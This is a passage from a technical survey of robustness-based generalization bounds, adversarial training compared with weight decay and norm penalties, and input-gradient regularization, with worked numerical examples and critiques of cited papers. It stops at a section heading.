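The neural-network formula does not include the number of units per layer, which agrees with Bartlett's earlier result that the size of the weights matters more than the number of units. The formula does depend on depth, and with α = 2, β = 1 and ten layers, the factor is 1,025, so keeping ε at 0.1 requires cells about 0.0001 wide.

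Xu and Mannor also defined pseudo-robustness, which exempts some training samples from the robustness condition and adds the exempted fraction, multiplied by M, to the bound. *Theoretical guarantees for neural estimators in parametric statistics* (2025) uses pseudo-robustness to handle inputs outside a bounded region, where a network's behavior is hard to control.

A good classifier needs low training error as well as a small gap between training and test error. A classifier that labels everything positive has a constant 0–1 loss within each label, so it satisfies the definition of robustness with K = 2 and ε = 0. Its training error is very close to its test error, but both are 50% when the classes are balanced.

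### How many samples the bound needs

The bound depends on K, which grows exponentially with the number of features. The table shows how many samples it takes to bring the second term of the bound down to 1 and to 0.1. It assumes features between 0 and 1, cells of side 0.1, two labels, M = 1 and a 5% chance that the bound fails.

| Features | Cells K | Samples for a term of 1 | Samples for a term of 0.1 |
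| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20 | 34 | 3,400 |
| 2 | 200 | 280 | 28,000 |
| 3 | 2,000 | 2,800 | 280,000 |
| 10 | 2 × 10^10 | 2.8 × 10^10 | 2.8 × 10^12 |

A gap can never exceed 1 when M = 1, so with ten features the bound is uninformative below about 28 billion samples. Larger cells don't solve the problem, because the loss can vary more within each one. Cells of side 0.5 reduce K to 2,048, but their diagonal is about 1.6, so the hinge loss of a linear SVM with ‖w‖ = 2 could vary by up to 3.2 within a cell.

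### Weak robustness

Xu and Mannor also made the stronger claim that robustness is both necessary and sufficient for learning. Their Theorem 18 states that an algorithm generalizes if and only if it is weakly robust. Here, "generalizes" means that the algorithm's expected loss on new data exceeds its training loss by an amount that vanishes as n grows.

Weak robustness requires, for each n, a collection D_n of test sets of size n with two properties. As n grows, the probability that a random test set belongs to D_n approaches 1, and the amount by which the largest average loss on any test set in D_n exceeds the training loss approaches 0.

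This definition allows D_n to be any collection of test sets and doesn't involve distance, cells or perturbations of individual samples. One can therefore choose the test sets on which the average loss is close to the training loss, and the proof that weak robustness is necessary uses this choice. The only other step, from the average loss on a large test set to the expected loss, follows from the law of large numbers. "Weakly robust" therefore means little more than "has nearly the same loss on most test sets as on the training set", which is close to the definition of generalizing.

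A model can be weakly robust and still be extremely sensitive to small perturbations. Suppose the inputs are always whole numbers from 1 to 10, and a classifier labels these correctly but gives the wrong label to every number in between. It makes no errors on new data, so it generalizes and is weakly robust. But an adversary who can move inputs by 0.001 can make it fail on every sample. The theorem is correct, but it does not show that protection against small perturbations is necessary for learning.

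### Counting only the occupied cells

Most of the K cells usually contain no training data. Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds*, used this to improve the bound. If T is the number of cells that contain at least one training sample, the expected loss exceeds the training loss by at most

ε + ζ[(√2 + 1)√(T ln(2K/δ)/n) + 2T ln(2K/δ)/n]

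with probability at least 1 − δ. K now appears only inside a logarithm. The factor ζ is the largest loss of the trained model, whereas M had to cover every model the algorithm might have returned.

The difficulty is to bound the probability that a new sample falls in an empty cell. Kawaguchi and colleagues do this using the occupied cells. The observed shares of these cells add up to 1, and their true probabilities are unlikely to be much lower, so little probability is left for all the empty cells together. They therefore need estimates for only T cells.

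In the ten-feature example, suppose the data occupy 1,000 of the 20 billion cells. With ζ = 1 and δ = 0.05, the sampling term falls below 1 at about 260,000 samples instead of 28 billion. This improvement depends on the data being concentrated. Kawaguchi and colleagues prove that if the cells' probabilities fall off exponentially or faster, T grows only logarithmically with n. If the data are spread evenly over the cube, almost every sample falls in its own cell, T is close to n, and the bound stays above 1. Some dependence of this kind is unavoidable, since Qian and colleagues had shown that the worst distributions require the √K term.

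Kawaguchi and colleagues compared K with T on synthetic data and seven image data sets, including MNIST's handwritten digits. With cells of side 0.1, T was far smaller than K in every case. They did not report the value of the full bound, and ε is the same in the old and new versions of the bound.

A small T/K is not enough, as a calculation for MNIST shows. Each image has 784 pixels, and splitting each pixel's range into ten intervals of width 0.1 gives K = 10^784 cells, so ln(2K/δ) is about 1,809 for δ = 0.05. With 60,000 images and a loss of at most 1, the new sampling term is below 1 only if the images occupy three cells or fewer. The actual number of occupied cells must be far higher, because two images share a cell only if they agree to within 0.1 in every pixel.

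Kawaguchi and colleagues also reduced K by randomly projecting the images onto three dimensions. They report that about 60,000 images occupied fewer than 30 of 100 cells, and they again describe their bound as significantly tighter. But with M = ζ = 1, the new sampling term is larger than the old one, at about 0.16 if 29 cells are occupied, compared with about 0.05. The appendix describes a partition into 1,000 cells rather than 100, which gives 0.18 for the new term and 0.15 for the old. Very different images can also have similar projections, so these cells may have a large ε.

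### Local robustness

Reducing the sampling term does not reduce ε. Than, Phan and Vu (2024) point out in *Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization* that, for the 0–1 loss, a single error can raise ε to 1. If the model correctly classifies a training sample but would misclassify another possible sample in the same cell, their losses differ by 1. Because ε is the largest such difference over all cells, the bound is then above 1 however much data there is.

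They argue that when the classes overlap, this happens for every finite partition, even with the best possible classifier. The claim about every partition is too strong, because dividing the samples into those the best classifier gets right and those it gets wrong gives two cells with ε = 0. But nobody knows this partition in advance, and the problem does occur with ordinary cells.

Than and colleagues replace the single worst difference with an average over the cells, weighting each cell by its share of the training samples. They tested this approach with 10,000 cells on 20 networks trained on the 1.28 million images of ImageNet. The table gives the results for one of the least accurate networks and for the most accurate one.

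| | ResNet18 V1 | Swin Transformer B V2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test error | 0.302 | 0.159 |
| Bound of Kawaguchi and colleagues | 1.527 | 1.345 |
| Worst difference in each cell, averaged over cells | 1.527 | 1.342 |
| Average difference in each cell, averaged over cells | 0.917 | 0.551 |
| Average loss in each cell, averaged over cells | 0.625 | 0.444 |

Taking the worst case in each cell separately barely helped, because almost every cell contained some error. The bounds fell below 1 only when averages replaced the worst cases. The last version has no robustness term and adds up the expected loss in each occupied cell, which is close to the definition of the overall expected loss.

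Than and colleagues had to estimate the quantities within the cells from 50,000 held-out images. Anyone with those images can measure the test error directly and more accurately. The averaged bounds describe where a network makes its errors, but they don't explain from the training data alone why it makes so few.

Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, say that bounds based on robustness, stability or complexity are typically vacuous for modern networks. They propose a bound that drops the robustness term and needs only the training data. Their main theorem cannot be right as stated, because it lets the model depend on the training data in any way, without a condition such as robustness to connect the loss at the training samples to the loss around them. The memorizing model described earlier is a counterexample when inputs are continuous and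 100 million samples are spread over 1,000 equally likely cells. For a suitable choice of the theorem's constants, the theorem implies that the expected 0–1 loss is at most about 0.08 with 98% probability, but the true value is 1.

### Explanations based on complexity and stability

The norm penalty also limits how complex a pattern the classifier can fit and how much any single training sample can affect the result. The older explanations of why regularization works are based on these two effects.

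Rademacher complexity is a common measure of the complexity of a set of functions. *Generalization Error in Deep Learning* (Jakubovitz, Giryes and Rodrigues, 2018) describes it as the set's ability to fit random labels. For linear functions with ‖w‖ ≤ A and inputs of length at most R, the complexity is at most AR/√n, where n is the number of training examples. The gap between the expected hinge loss on new data and the average hinge loss on the training data is at most twice the complexity, plus a term for the chance of an unlucky sample.

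Ten features between 0 and 1 give R = √10. With A = 5 and 100,000 samples, the complexity is at most 0.05 and contributes at most 0.1 to the bound on the gap. The original robustness bound needed billions of samples for the same ten features. For a linear SVM, the complexity bound is far tighter than the robustness bound of Xu and colleagues, who had criticized complexity bounds as often too pessimistic. It also shows directly how the norm of the weights affects the gap.

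Complexity also explains why the kernel that is 1 for identical inputs and 0 otherwise fails on new data. Fitting n different samples with margins of 1 and no offset requires ‖w‖ = √n. Since R = 1 for this kernel, the complexity bound is √n/√n = 1 and doesn't shrink as n grows. The actual gap is also 1, because the hinge loss is 0 on the training samples and 1 on new inputs.

Deep networks often have many more parameters than training samples, and Jakubovitz and colleagues conclude that the classical complexity measures fail to explain why these networks still do well on new data. The ImageNet results above show that worst-case robustness bounds have not explained this either.

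An algorithm is uniformly stable if removing one training sample changes the loss at any point by at most a small amount β, which shrinks as the number of training samples n grows. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) says that stability is probably the only widely used technique for proving generalization bounds besides uniform convergence, which includes complexity bounds.

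Kawaguchi and colleagues quote a stability result for least squares with a penalty of λw², one input between 0 and 1, and targets between 0 and B. In this case, β is at most 2B²/(λn). With B = 1, λ = 0.1 and n = 1,000 samples, this bound is 0.02, and the gap averaged over training sets is at most twice that. A stronger penalty lowers this bound, so stability also explains why regularization helps, without dividing the input space into cells.

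The Lasso is robust in the sense of Xu and Mannor but not stable. If two features are nearly interchangeable in the training data, removing one sample can make the Lasso switch from one to the other, which changes its predictions wherever the two features differ. Kawaguchi and colleagues also construct a regression problem with rare large outliers in which their robustness bound is tighter than the stability bound, because B² is large while the data occupy few cells.

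## Is adversarial training of a linear model the same as penalizing its weights?

For each training sample, adversarial training finds the perturbation of size at most ε that raises the loss the most, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss at the perturbed input. Each sample has its own budget, so the shared-budget theorem of Xu and colleagues does not apply. For a linear model, the worst perturbation has a simple formula. The dual norm of the weights appears again, but inside each sample's loss instead of in a separate penalty.

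### The norm inside the loss

A perturbation of size at most ε can lower a sample's margin by up to ε‖w‖_*, and lowering the margin never reduces the hinge loss. The worst-case loss of a sample is therefore

max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b) + ε‖w‖_*)

Each sample has its own budget, so the worst-case total is the sum of these terms. The table applies the formula to the earlier three-point example, with w = 1, b = 0 and ε = 0.5. The last column adds the full ε‖w‖_* = 0.5 to every sample's loss, as a separate penalty would.

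| Point and label | Margin | Ordinary loss | Worst-case loss | Loss plus penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1, labeled +1 | −1 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0, labeled −1 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3, labeled +1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Total | | 3 | 4 | 4.5 |

The two totals differ because the point at 3 is too far from the boundary for the adversary to raise its loss. In general, a sample with a margin of 1 or less adds the full ε‖w‖_*, and a sample with a margin of at least 1 + ε‖w‖_* adds nothing. Adversarial training therefore resembles a norm penalty whose coefficient is roughly ε times the number of samples on or inside the margin. With 1,000 samples and ε = 0.01, the coefficient is 10 if all the samples are on or inside the margin, but about 0.5 if only 50 are. The coefficient usually falls as training improves the classifier.

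The two methods can therefore produce different classifiers. For the two separable samples at +2 and −2, with b = 0 and ε = 0.5, the worst-case loss is zero for every w ≥ 2/3. A penalty with the matching coefficient, 2 × 0.5 = 1, gives w = 0.5, where the worst-case loss is 0.5.

Ribeiro and colleagues prove a general version of the formula in their 2023 paper on linear regression. For any convex loss that never increases with the margin, the worst-case loss is the original loss evaluated at the margin minus ε‖w‖_*. This result and the theorem of Xu, Caramanis and Mannor concern different budgets, and neither is a special case of the other, although Ribeiro and colleagues describe theirs as a generalization.

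### Logistic regression and weight decay

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, compared adversarial training with weight decay (a penalty on the weights). They argued that linear behavior in many dimensions is enough to explain why tiny changes to an image can fool a classifier, because small changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in the score.

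The fast gradient sign method attacks a classifier by changing every input coordinate by ε, using the sign of the input gradient to choose the direction that raises the loss. For logistic regression, this is exactly the worst ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε. In a test on a logistic classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s, changing each pixel by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

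Training on the worst perturbation means minimizing the average of

log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖_1 − y(w·x + b)))

(The formula in the paper also multiplies the norm by the label y. This must be a slip, because the perturbation would then reduce the loss of samples labeled −1.)

The table shows how much the loss of one sample increases when ε‖w‖_1 = 0.5. An ℓ1 penalty with coefficient ε would add 0.5 in every row.

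| Margin | Increase in hinge loss | Increase in logistic loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0.39 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.28 |
| 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.004 |

Goodfellow and colleagues considered this the most important difference between the two methods. In adversarial training, the effect of the norm can fade once the model makes confident, correct predictions, whereas weight decay continues to apply even when the margins are good. They therefore called weight decay more "worst case" than adversarial training. This fading is not guaranteed, because if a model is too simple to fit the data, its margins stay small and adversarial training makes the underfitting worse.

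The overestimate grows when there are more than two classes, because weight decay acts as if the adversary could choose a separate perturbation for each class's score. Suppose the true class has weights (1, 1), a rival class has weights (1, −1), and the adversary can change each input coordinate by up to ε = 0.1. Separate perturbations could lower the true class's score by 0.2 and raise the rival's by 0.2, changing the difference between them by 0.4. But lowering the true class's score that much requires decreasing the first coordinate, while raising the rival's requires increasing it, so a single perturbation can change the difference by only 0.2.

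A useful weight decay coefficient should therefore be smaller than ε. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on MNIST with maxout networks, whose units output the largest of several linear functions. Adversarial training worked well with ε = 0.25. An ℓ1 penalty on the first layer was too strong even with a coefficient of 0.0025, a hundred times smaller, and left the training error above 5%. Smaller coefficients let the network train but did not improve its results on new data. The factor of 100 is weak evidence about linear classifiers, because the penalty added up the weights into hundreds of hidden units, while a linear classifier has a single score.

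*Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) revisited logistic regression on 3s and 7s. With a coefficient of 3.25, both ℓ1 and ℓ2 weight decay gave a test error of about 4%. Under the fast gradient sign attack, the error was 43% with ℓ1 and 64% with ℓ2. One would expect the ℓ1 penalty to do better, because the ℓ1 norm is the dual of the ℓ∞ norm that limits this attack. Weight decay can therefore give a linear classifier some protection, though here the error on unaltered images was more than twice the 1.6% that Goodfellow and colleagues reported.

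The fading norm also affects where training ends. If some linear classifier labels every perturbed training sample correctly, multiplying its weights and offset by a larger and larger number brings the adversarial logistic loss ever closer to zero. No finite weights minimize the loss, whereas an added norm penalty would keep the weights finite. A proof in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) gives a minimum rate of growth for gradient descent under ℓ∞ attacks. After t steps of size η, the weights extend along a certain fixed direction by at least

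(1/γ) log(1 + ηγ²t/2)

where γ measures the margin that remains under attack. For γ = 0.1 and η = 1, this is about 39 after 10,000 steps and 85 after a million.

### Matching the penalty to the attack

The norm that limits the attack determines which norm of the weights enters the loss. ℓ∞ attacks lead to the ℓ1 norm, Euclidean attacks to the Euclidean norm, and ℓ1 attacks to the ℓ∞ norm. Security researchers have used this pairing to design spam and malware detectors.

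*On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (Demontis, Russu and colleagues, 2017) studies evasion attacks, in which an attacker alters a malicious sample so that a trained classifier accepts it as legitimate. A spammer wants to change as few words as possible, which can be modeled as an ℓ1 limit on the changes. The matching penalty is the ℓ∞ norm of the weights, which is the largest absolute weight, and it favors weights of equal size. For example, if four words have weights (4, 0, 0, 0), adding or removing one word can change the score by 4, but the same change takes all four words if the weights are (1, 1, 1, 1). Earlier researchers had recommended even weights on intuition, and the dual norm gives a reason for them.

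Demontis and colleagues take the pairing of attack norm and dual-norm regularizer from the shared-budget theorem, although a spammer has a separate limit for each email and does not alter legitimate mail. The pairing still holds because it depends only on how far one perturbation can move one score. An exact robust hinge loss for this attacker would add ε‖w‖_* only to the terms for malicious samples.

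They tested SVMs with five penalties on detecting spam and malicious PDFs. The spam data came from about 75,000 emails, each described by the presence or absence of 200 words. The PDF data came from about 11,500 files, each described by counts of 114 keywords. For each task they drew 500 legitimate and 500 malicious samples, used half for training and half for testing, and repeated this five times. The attacker knew the classifier completely and altered every malicious test sample.

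The SVM with the ℓ∞ penalty was the most robust as the number of changed words or keywords grew. But it uses nearly all the features, which makes it slower and harder to interpret. Demontis and colleagues therefore proposed a compromise, the octagonal penalty (1 − ρ)‖w‖_1 + ρ‖w‖_∞ with ρ between 0 and 1. The resulting SVM was somewhat less secure but had many more weights equal to zero. They chose each SVM's settings with a score that rewarded even and sparse weights as well as accuracy, so the differences between the SVMs were not due to the penalty alone.

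*Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017) applied the idea to Drebin, a linear SVM that detects Android malware from features such as an app's permissions and system calls. Changing K of these yes-or-no features can lower the score by at most the sum of the K largest absolute weights. The secured version, Sec-SVM, therefore sets upper and lower limits on every weight, and the limits can be tighter for features that are easy to manipulate. Sec-SVM's weights were more even than those of earlier heuristic methods, and it was also more secure.

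The Android study concluded that security and sparsity conflict, since spreading weights evenly requires many features. But whether they conflict depends on what the attacker can do. For instance, adding a keyword to a PDF file is easy, while removing one may break the file. If an attacker can only add words, up to k of them, then only words with negative weights can lower a spam filter's score. A filter with no negative weights is therefore completely safe from this attack, whatever the norm of its weights. This uncertainty set is not symmetric, so it falls outside the family that Xu and colleagues considered.

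*Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) tested such filters. Adding 7 words got every spam message in a 2006 data set past an ordinary classifier, and adding 4 words did the same for a 2007 data set. Filters without negative weights were immune to added words. They were also sparse, because every word typical of legitimate mail had a weight of zero. But they were less accurate when not under attack, and a spammer could still evade them by removing suspicious words.

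### Linear regression and exact fits

In regression, as described earlier, the adversary can increase the absolute value of every residual by ε‖w‖_*. If the loss is the absolute error, the average loss therefore rises by exactly ε‖w‖_* on any dataset, so adversarial training is the same as adding a norm penalty.

With the squared error, the loss is the average of (|r_i| + ε‖w‖_*)², where r_i is the residual of sample i. Multiplying out the square gives

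(1/m) Σ r_i² + 2εA‖w‖_* + ε²‖w‖_*²

where A is the average absolute residual. The last term is a squared norm penalty. The middle term is a norm penalty whose strength depends on how well the model fits. For w = (3, −4), a Euclidean ε of 0.1 and residuals of 1 and 7, the three terms are 25, 4 and 0.25, for a total of 29.25. In the earlier Wasserstein example with the same numbers, the adversary could move the second sample farther than the first, and the worst case was 30.25.

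The middle term has an unusual effect when there are more features than samples. Many weight vectors then fit the training data exactly, and the one with the smallest norm is called the minimum-norm interpolator. Ridge regression and the Lasso approach such a solution as their penalties shrink to zero. *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (2022) reported that adversarial training reaches it at a positive radius, and the 2023 paper by Ribeiro and colleagues gives the full result. If the rows of the input table X are linearly independent, the interpolator with the smallest ‖w‖_* is a solution exactly when ε is positive and at most

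ε̄ = 1/(m · max|α_i|)

where α is the vector that maximizes α·y subject to ‖Xᵀα‖ ≤ 1.

For example, let two samples have inputs (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) and targets 1 and 3, and let the attacks be Euclidean. For any ε below the threshold of about 0.53, adversarial training returns w = (1, 3, 0), which fits both targets exactly. Ridge regression shrinks both weights for any positive penalty.

The reason is how the terms of each loss change near an exact fit. Suppose one residual grows from zero to a small t so that w can be shorter. Under ridge regression, the squared error rises in proportion to t² and the penalty falls in proportion to t, so a small enough change always lowers the total loss. Under adversarial training, the middle term also rises, in proportion to εt. For small ε, this increase outweighs the reduction from shortening w, which is proportional to ε²t.

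At the other extreme, all the weights are zero exactly when ε is at least ‖Xᵀy‖/‖y‖_1, which is about 0.79 in the example. Ridge regression with a finite penalty sets all the weights to zero only if Xᵀy = 0.

In experiments with 60 samples and 200 features, the training error dropped abruptly to zero as ε was lowered to the predicted threshold. The threshold rose with the number of features in most of the data models Ribeiro and colleagues tried. They relate a high threshold to robustness on new data by bounding how much an attack of size ε_test can raise the root mean squared error. Their bound simplifies to ε_test‖w‖_* because the interpolator has no training residuals. This simplified bound holds for any linear model, so the threshold adds no protection beyond what the norm already measures.

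### When the solution matches ridge regression or the Lasso

Between the two extremes, adversarial training can follow the same path of solutions as a standard penalty. Ribeiro and colleagues prove this when every target is positive, every feature has an average of zero and the weights are small enough that no prediction exceeds its target. All the residuals are then positive, and their average A equals the average target ȳ, because the predictions average to zero. The loss becomes

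mean squared error + 2εȳ‖w‖_* + ε²‖w‖_*²

The penalty now depends on the data only through the constant ȳ, and it always increases with ‖w‖_*. Each solution is therefore also a Lasso solution (for ℓ∞ attacks) or a ridge solution (for Euclidean attacks) with some penalty coefficient. Because this model has no offset, adding 100 to every target would make the penalty stronger, so it would be sensible to check how the targets are scaled before interpreting ε.

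When the inputs are symmetric around zero, adversarial training and penalizing the weights still give approximately the same result without these conditions. On a data set of 442 diabetes patients with 10 features, the coefficients from ℓ∞ adversarial training were almost indistinguishable from the Lasso's across the whole range of penalties.

The square-root Lasso and adversarial training with squared error both minimize the worst-case length of the residual vector, but over different uncertainty sets. The square-root Lasso protects against errors whose size is limited in each feature (column of X), while adversarial training limits the size of the error in each training example (row of X).

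### Choosing the radius without knowing the noise

The Lasso's penalty coefficient should be proportional to the noise in the targets, which is usually unknown. Ribeiro and colleagues show that ℓ∞ adversarial training, like the square-root Lasso, avoids this problem. Suppose the targets come from true weights w° plus a noise vector e. If ε exceeds 3‖Xᵀe‖_∞/‖e‖_1, the average squared difference between the fitted and true predictions is at most

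8ε‖w°‖_1 (‖e‖_1/m + 10ε‖w°‖_1)

Doubling the noise doubles the numerator and denominator of the condition on ε, so the required radius stays the same. For Gaussian noise and bounded inputs with d features, the radius can be proportional to √(log d/m). The resulting error bound shrinks at the same rate as the Lasso's, but reaching that rate with the Lasso requires knowing the noise level.

One can choose ε by generating many random Gaussian target vectors e, computing ‖Xᵀe‖_∞/‖e‖_1 for each, and taking the 95th percentile. Adversarial training then sets every weight to zero in 95% of cases where the targets are pure noise, by the condition for a zero solution. This default leaves out the factor of 3 in the theorem, so its guarantee doesn't formally apply.

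Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training*, compared this default with a Lasso tuned by cross-validation. When used to predict a trait of 504 wheat lines from their genomes, the default explained 35% of the variance and the Lasso 38%, a difference well within the uncertainty of both estimates. They also attacked the test inputs of seven other data sets, with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.2, and adversarial training did better on all seven. The gap was small for diamond prices, where R² (the share of variance explained) was 0.64 against 0.61, and large for the abalone data, where it was 0.18 against −0.37. A negative R² means that always predicting the average would have been better. The comparison under attack gave adversarial training an advantage, since cross-validation had tuned the Lasso for clean data.

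Their algorithm makes the link to ridge regression concrete. For Euclidean attacks it uses the identity

(|r| + ε‖w‖)² = min over 0 < η < 1 of r²/η + ε²‖w‖²/(1 − η)

For fixed values of η, one per sample, the problem is a ridge regression with weighted samples. The algorithm solves this regression, updates each η and repeats. The best η gives a sample with residual r the weight 1 + ε‖w‖/|r|. If ε‖w‖ = 0.5, a residual of 1 gives a weight of 1.5 and a residual of 0.1 gives a weight of 6. Samples that the model already fits well get more weight, which helps explain why adversarial training can end in an exact fit. A similar method for ℓ∞ attacks solved the wheat problem in under five minutes, while a general-purpose solver had not finished after a day.

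For classification, replacing the norm in the loss with an extra variable that must be at least ε‖w‖_* removes the kinks that the norm creates, which allows faster methods to work. The error bound after k steps shrinks like 1/k² with an accelerated method, compared with 1/√k for ordinary gradient descent on the fast gradient sign loss.

In *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, Ribeiro and colleagues extend the regression results to kernels by perturbing the mapped inputs. The loss of a sample with residual r is again (|r| + ε‖f‖_H)², where f is the fitted function and ‖f‖_H is its norm in the feature space. Let R be the norm of the true function, σ the size of the noise, and γ a measure of how closely a function of norm 1 can follow noise of unit size. With ε = γ, one of their bounds on the average squared error becomes

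32σRγ + 16R²γ²

For common kernels, γ is of order 1/√m and does not depend on σ, so one can again set the radius without knowing the noise level. In the paper's experiments, adversarial training with a default radius often did about as well as kernel ridge regression with a cross-validated penalty.

### A ridge penalty that changes during training

The results so far compare final solutions. *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (Sabelli, 2026) analyzes the path training takes to reach them. The setting is linear regression with many features, Gaussian inputs centered at zero and Euclidean attacks. Training uses stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights after each new sample.

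For Gaussian residuals, the average absolute residual A is √(2/π), or about 0.8, times the root mean square residual s. Substituting this into the expanded loss and taking the gradient gives the ordinary least-squares gradient plus a multiple of w, which is also the form of a ridge regression gradient. Let q = ‖w‖/s. Compared with ordinary training, the effective learning rate is larger by a factor of

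1 + 0.8εq

and the effective ridge coefficient is

(ε² + 0.8ε/q)/(1 + 0.8εq)

The table shows both for ε = 0.1.

| Weight norm ‖w‖ | Residual size s | q | Learning-rate factor | Ridge coefficient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1 | 1.01 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 1.08 | 0.083 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 10 | 1.80 | 0.010 |

When the weights are small and the fit is poor, adversarial training acts like ridge regression with a strong penalty. As the fit improves relative to the size of the weights, the penalty weakens and the effective steps get longer. The strength of the penalty at a given ε therefore depends on the current model as well as on the attack.

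The random fluctuations of the two methods differ slightly. Sabelli compares adversarial training with ridge regression that uses the same changing learning rate and penalty. As long as the error and the weights stay within fixed positive limits, the two paths differ over a given training period by at most a constant times ε²(1/2 − 1/π) ≈ 0.18ε².

If q converges, the final weights are those of a ridge regression with the corresponding fixed coefficient. That coefficient depends on the data and the learning rate, and can be found by solving an equation. If it is 0.083, for example, the model keeps about 92% of the true weight along a direction where the inputs have variance 1, but only about 11% where the variance is 0.01.

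Adversarial training also makes the learning rate harder to choose. In ordinary least squares without noise, a small enough constant learning rate brings the weights steadily closer to the solution, because the updates shrink to zero with the errors. Under attack, each sample still has a loss at the best weights, so the updates never vanish. Sabelli shows that no constant learning rate can then guarantee steady progress all the way to the minimum.

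## Why is adversarial training of deep networks described as gradient or Lipschitz regularization?

The formula for a linear model's worst perturbation relies on the score changing at the same rate everywhere. A deep network's rate of change varies with the input, and finding its exact worst perturbation is NP-hard. Researchers therefore usually approximate the network as linear near each training sample. Under this approximation, adversarial training resembles a penalty on the input gradient.

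### The first-order argument

Let ℓ(x) be the loss at input x, with the label and the weights held fixed, and let g be the input gradient at x. For a small perturbation δ,

ℓ(x + δ) ≈ ℓ(x) + g·δ

The adversary now has to maximize g·δ over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, where ε is a per-sample radius. This is the same problem as for a linear score, with g in place of w, so the dual norm gives the answer:

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(x + δ) ≈ ℓ(x) + ε‖g‖_*

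The worst-case loss, averaged over the training set, is approximately the ordinary loss plus ε times the average dual norm of the input gradient g. For ℓ∞ attacks, the dual norm is the ℓ1 norm, and the fast gradient sign method uses the perturbation that maximizes the first-order approximation of the loss.

For a linear classifier with margin μ and loss L(μ), the gradient is yL′(μ)w, and the penalty becomes ε|L′(μ)|‖w‖_*, which again contains the weight norm, now multiplied by the slope of the loss. The table compares this estimate with the exact increase in logistic loss when ε‖w‖_* = 0.5.

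| Margin | Slope of the loss (absolute value) | First-order increase | Exact increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| 1.2 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

The estimate is always slightly low here, because a convex loss lies above its tangent. With the hinge loss at a margin of 1.2, the slope is zero, so the estimate is zero, but the true increase is 0.3. For a network, whose loss is not a convex function of the input, the estimate can be too high or too low.

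### Who drew the conclusion

Two groups published the argument in November 2015. In *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015) started from the min-max problem, linearized the loss and obtained a penalty on the dual norm of the gradient for every ℓp limit on the perturbation. Setting p = ∞ gives the fast gradient sign method. They preferred p = 2 because the ℓ1 norm of the gradient treats some directions differently from others.

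They also derived a second-order term for p = 2, (ε²/2)‖g‖², by keeping the curvature of the loss function and dropping the curvature of the network itself. Their expansion therefore doesn't account for a network that curves sharply between a sample and its perturbed copy, which later turned out to be the main way the first-order argument fails.

Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015), in *Understanding Adversarial Training*, approached the subject through robust optimization. They wrote adversarial training as a min-max problem with a separate uncertainty set around each sample, and cited the theorem of Xu, Caramanis and Mannor as a precedent. That theorem, which concerns SVMs, is a looser precedent than it may appear because it requires the samples to share one perturbation budget. Their algorithm takes one gradient step to perturb the inputs and another to update the weights. They mention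 a gradient penalty only for the special case in which the perturbed inputs must stay on the low-dimensional surface where the data lie.

Drucker and LeCun proposed penalizing the input gradient in 1991, under the name double backpropagation, although Lyu and colleagues later believed that theirs was the first general method for doing so in complex models. The practical obstacle was the need to differentiate the gradient again, with respect to the weights. *Unifying Adversarial Training Algorithms with Flexible Deep Data Gradient Regularization* (2016) gave an efficient algorithm for this and suggested that gradient penalties could unify the existing versions of adversarial training. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) uses less computation by estimating the size of the gradient from the change in loss over one short step.

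### Testing the approximation

The first careful test of the approximation came from Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*. They considered the version of adversarial training that averages the loss on the original sample and the loss on its perturbed copy. To first order, this average is

ℓ(x) + (ε/2)‖g‖_*

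so the matching penalty has half the weight.

They trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 color photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes. Some networks had an explicit gradient penalty, and others used adversarial training with either one-step attacks or projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD takes several small steps that raise the loss and moves the perturbation back inside the allowed ball whenever it leaves. At a given regularization strength, the penalized networks had almost the same gradient norms, accuracy and vulnerability as the networks trained on the matching one-step attack. All these methods, including PGD, also gave about the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability.

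The attack used to measure vulnerability changed each pixel by at most 0.5% of its range. The usual radius for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or about 3.1%, which is six times as large. The experiment provides good evidence for the approximation at small radii but little at the radius most later work uses.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also studied the size of the penalty before training. Standard initialization gives each weight a variance of about 1/d, where d is the number of inputs to a unit. For a single linear unit connected to all d pixel values, each coordinate of the gradient then has an absolute value of about 1/√d, so the ℓ1 norm, the sum of these d absolute values, is about √d. They proved the same growth for a wide class of deep networks at initialization. Enlarging an image from 32 to 256 pixels per side multiplies d by 64 and the expected damage from a small ℓ∞ attack by 8. In experiments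 with enlarged CIFAR-10 images, the growth persisted after training, although strong adversarial training reduced it.

Their networks also had much larger gradients on test images than on training images. The gap widened during training, as gradient norms fell on the training data and rose on the test data. A gradient penalty acts only at the training samples, so even a perfect first-order equivalence would not guarantee small gradients on new data.

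### Projected gradient ascent and the power method

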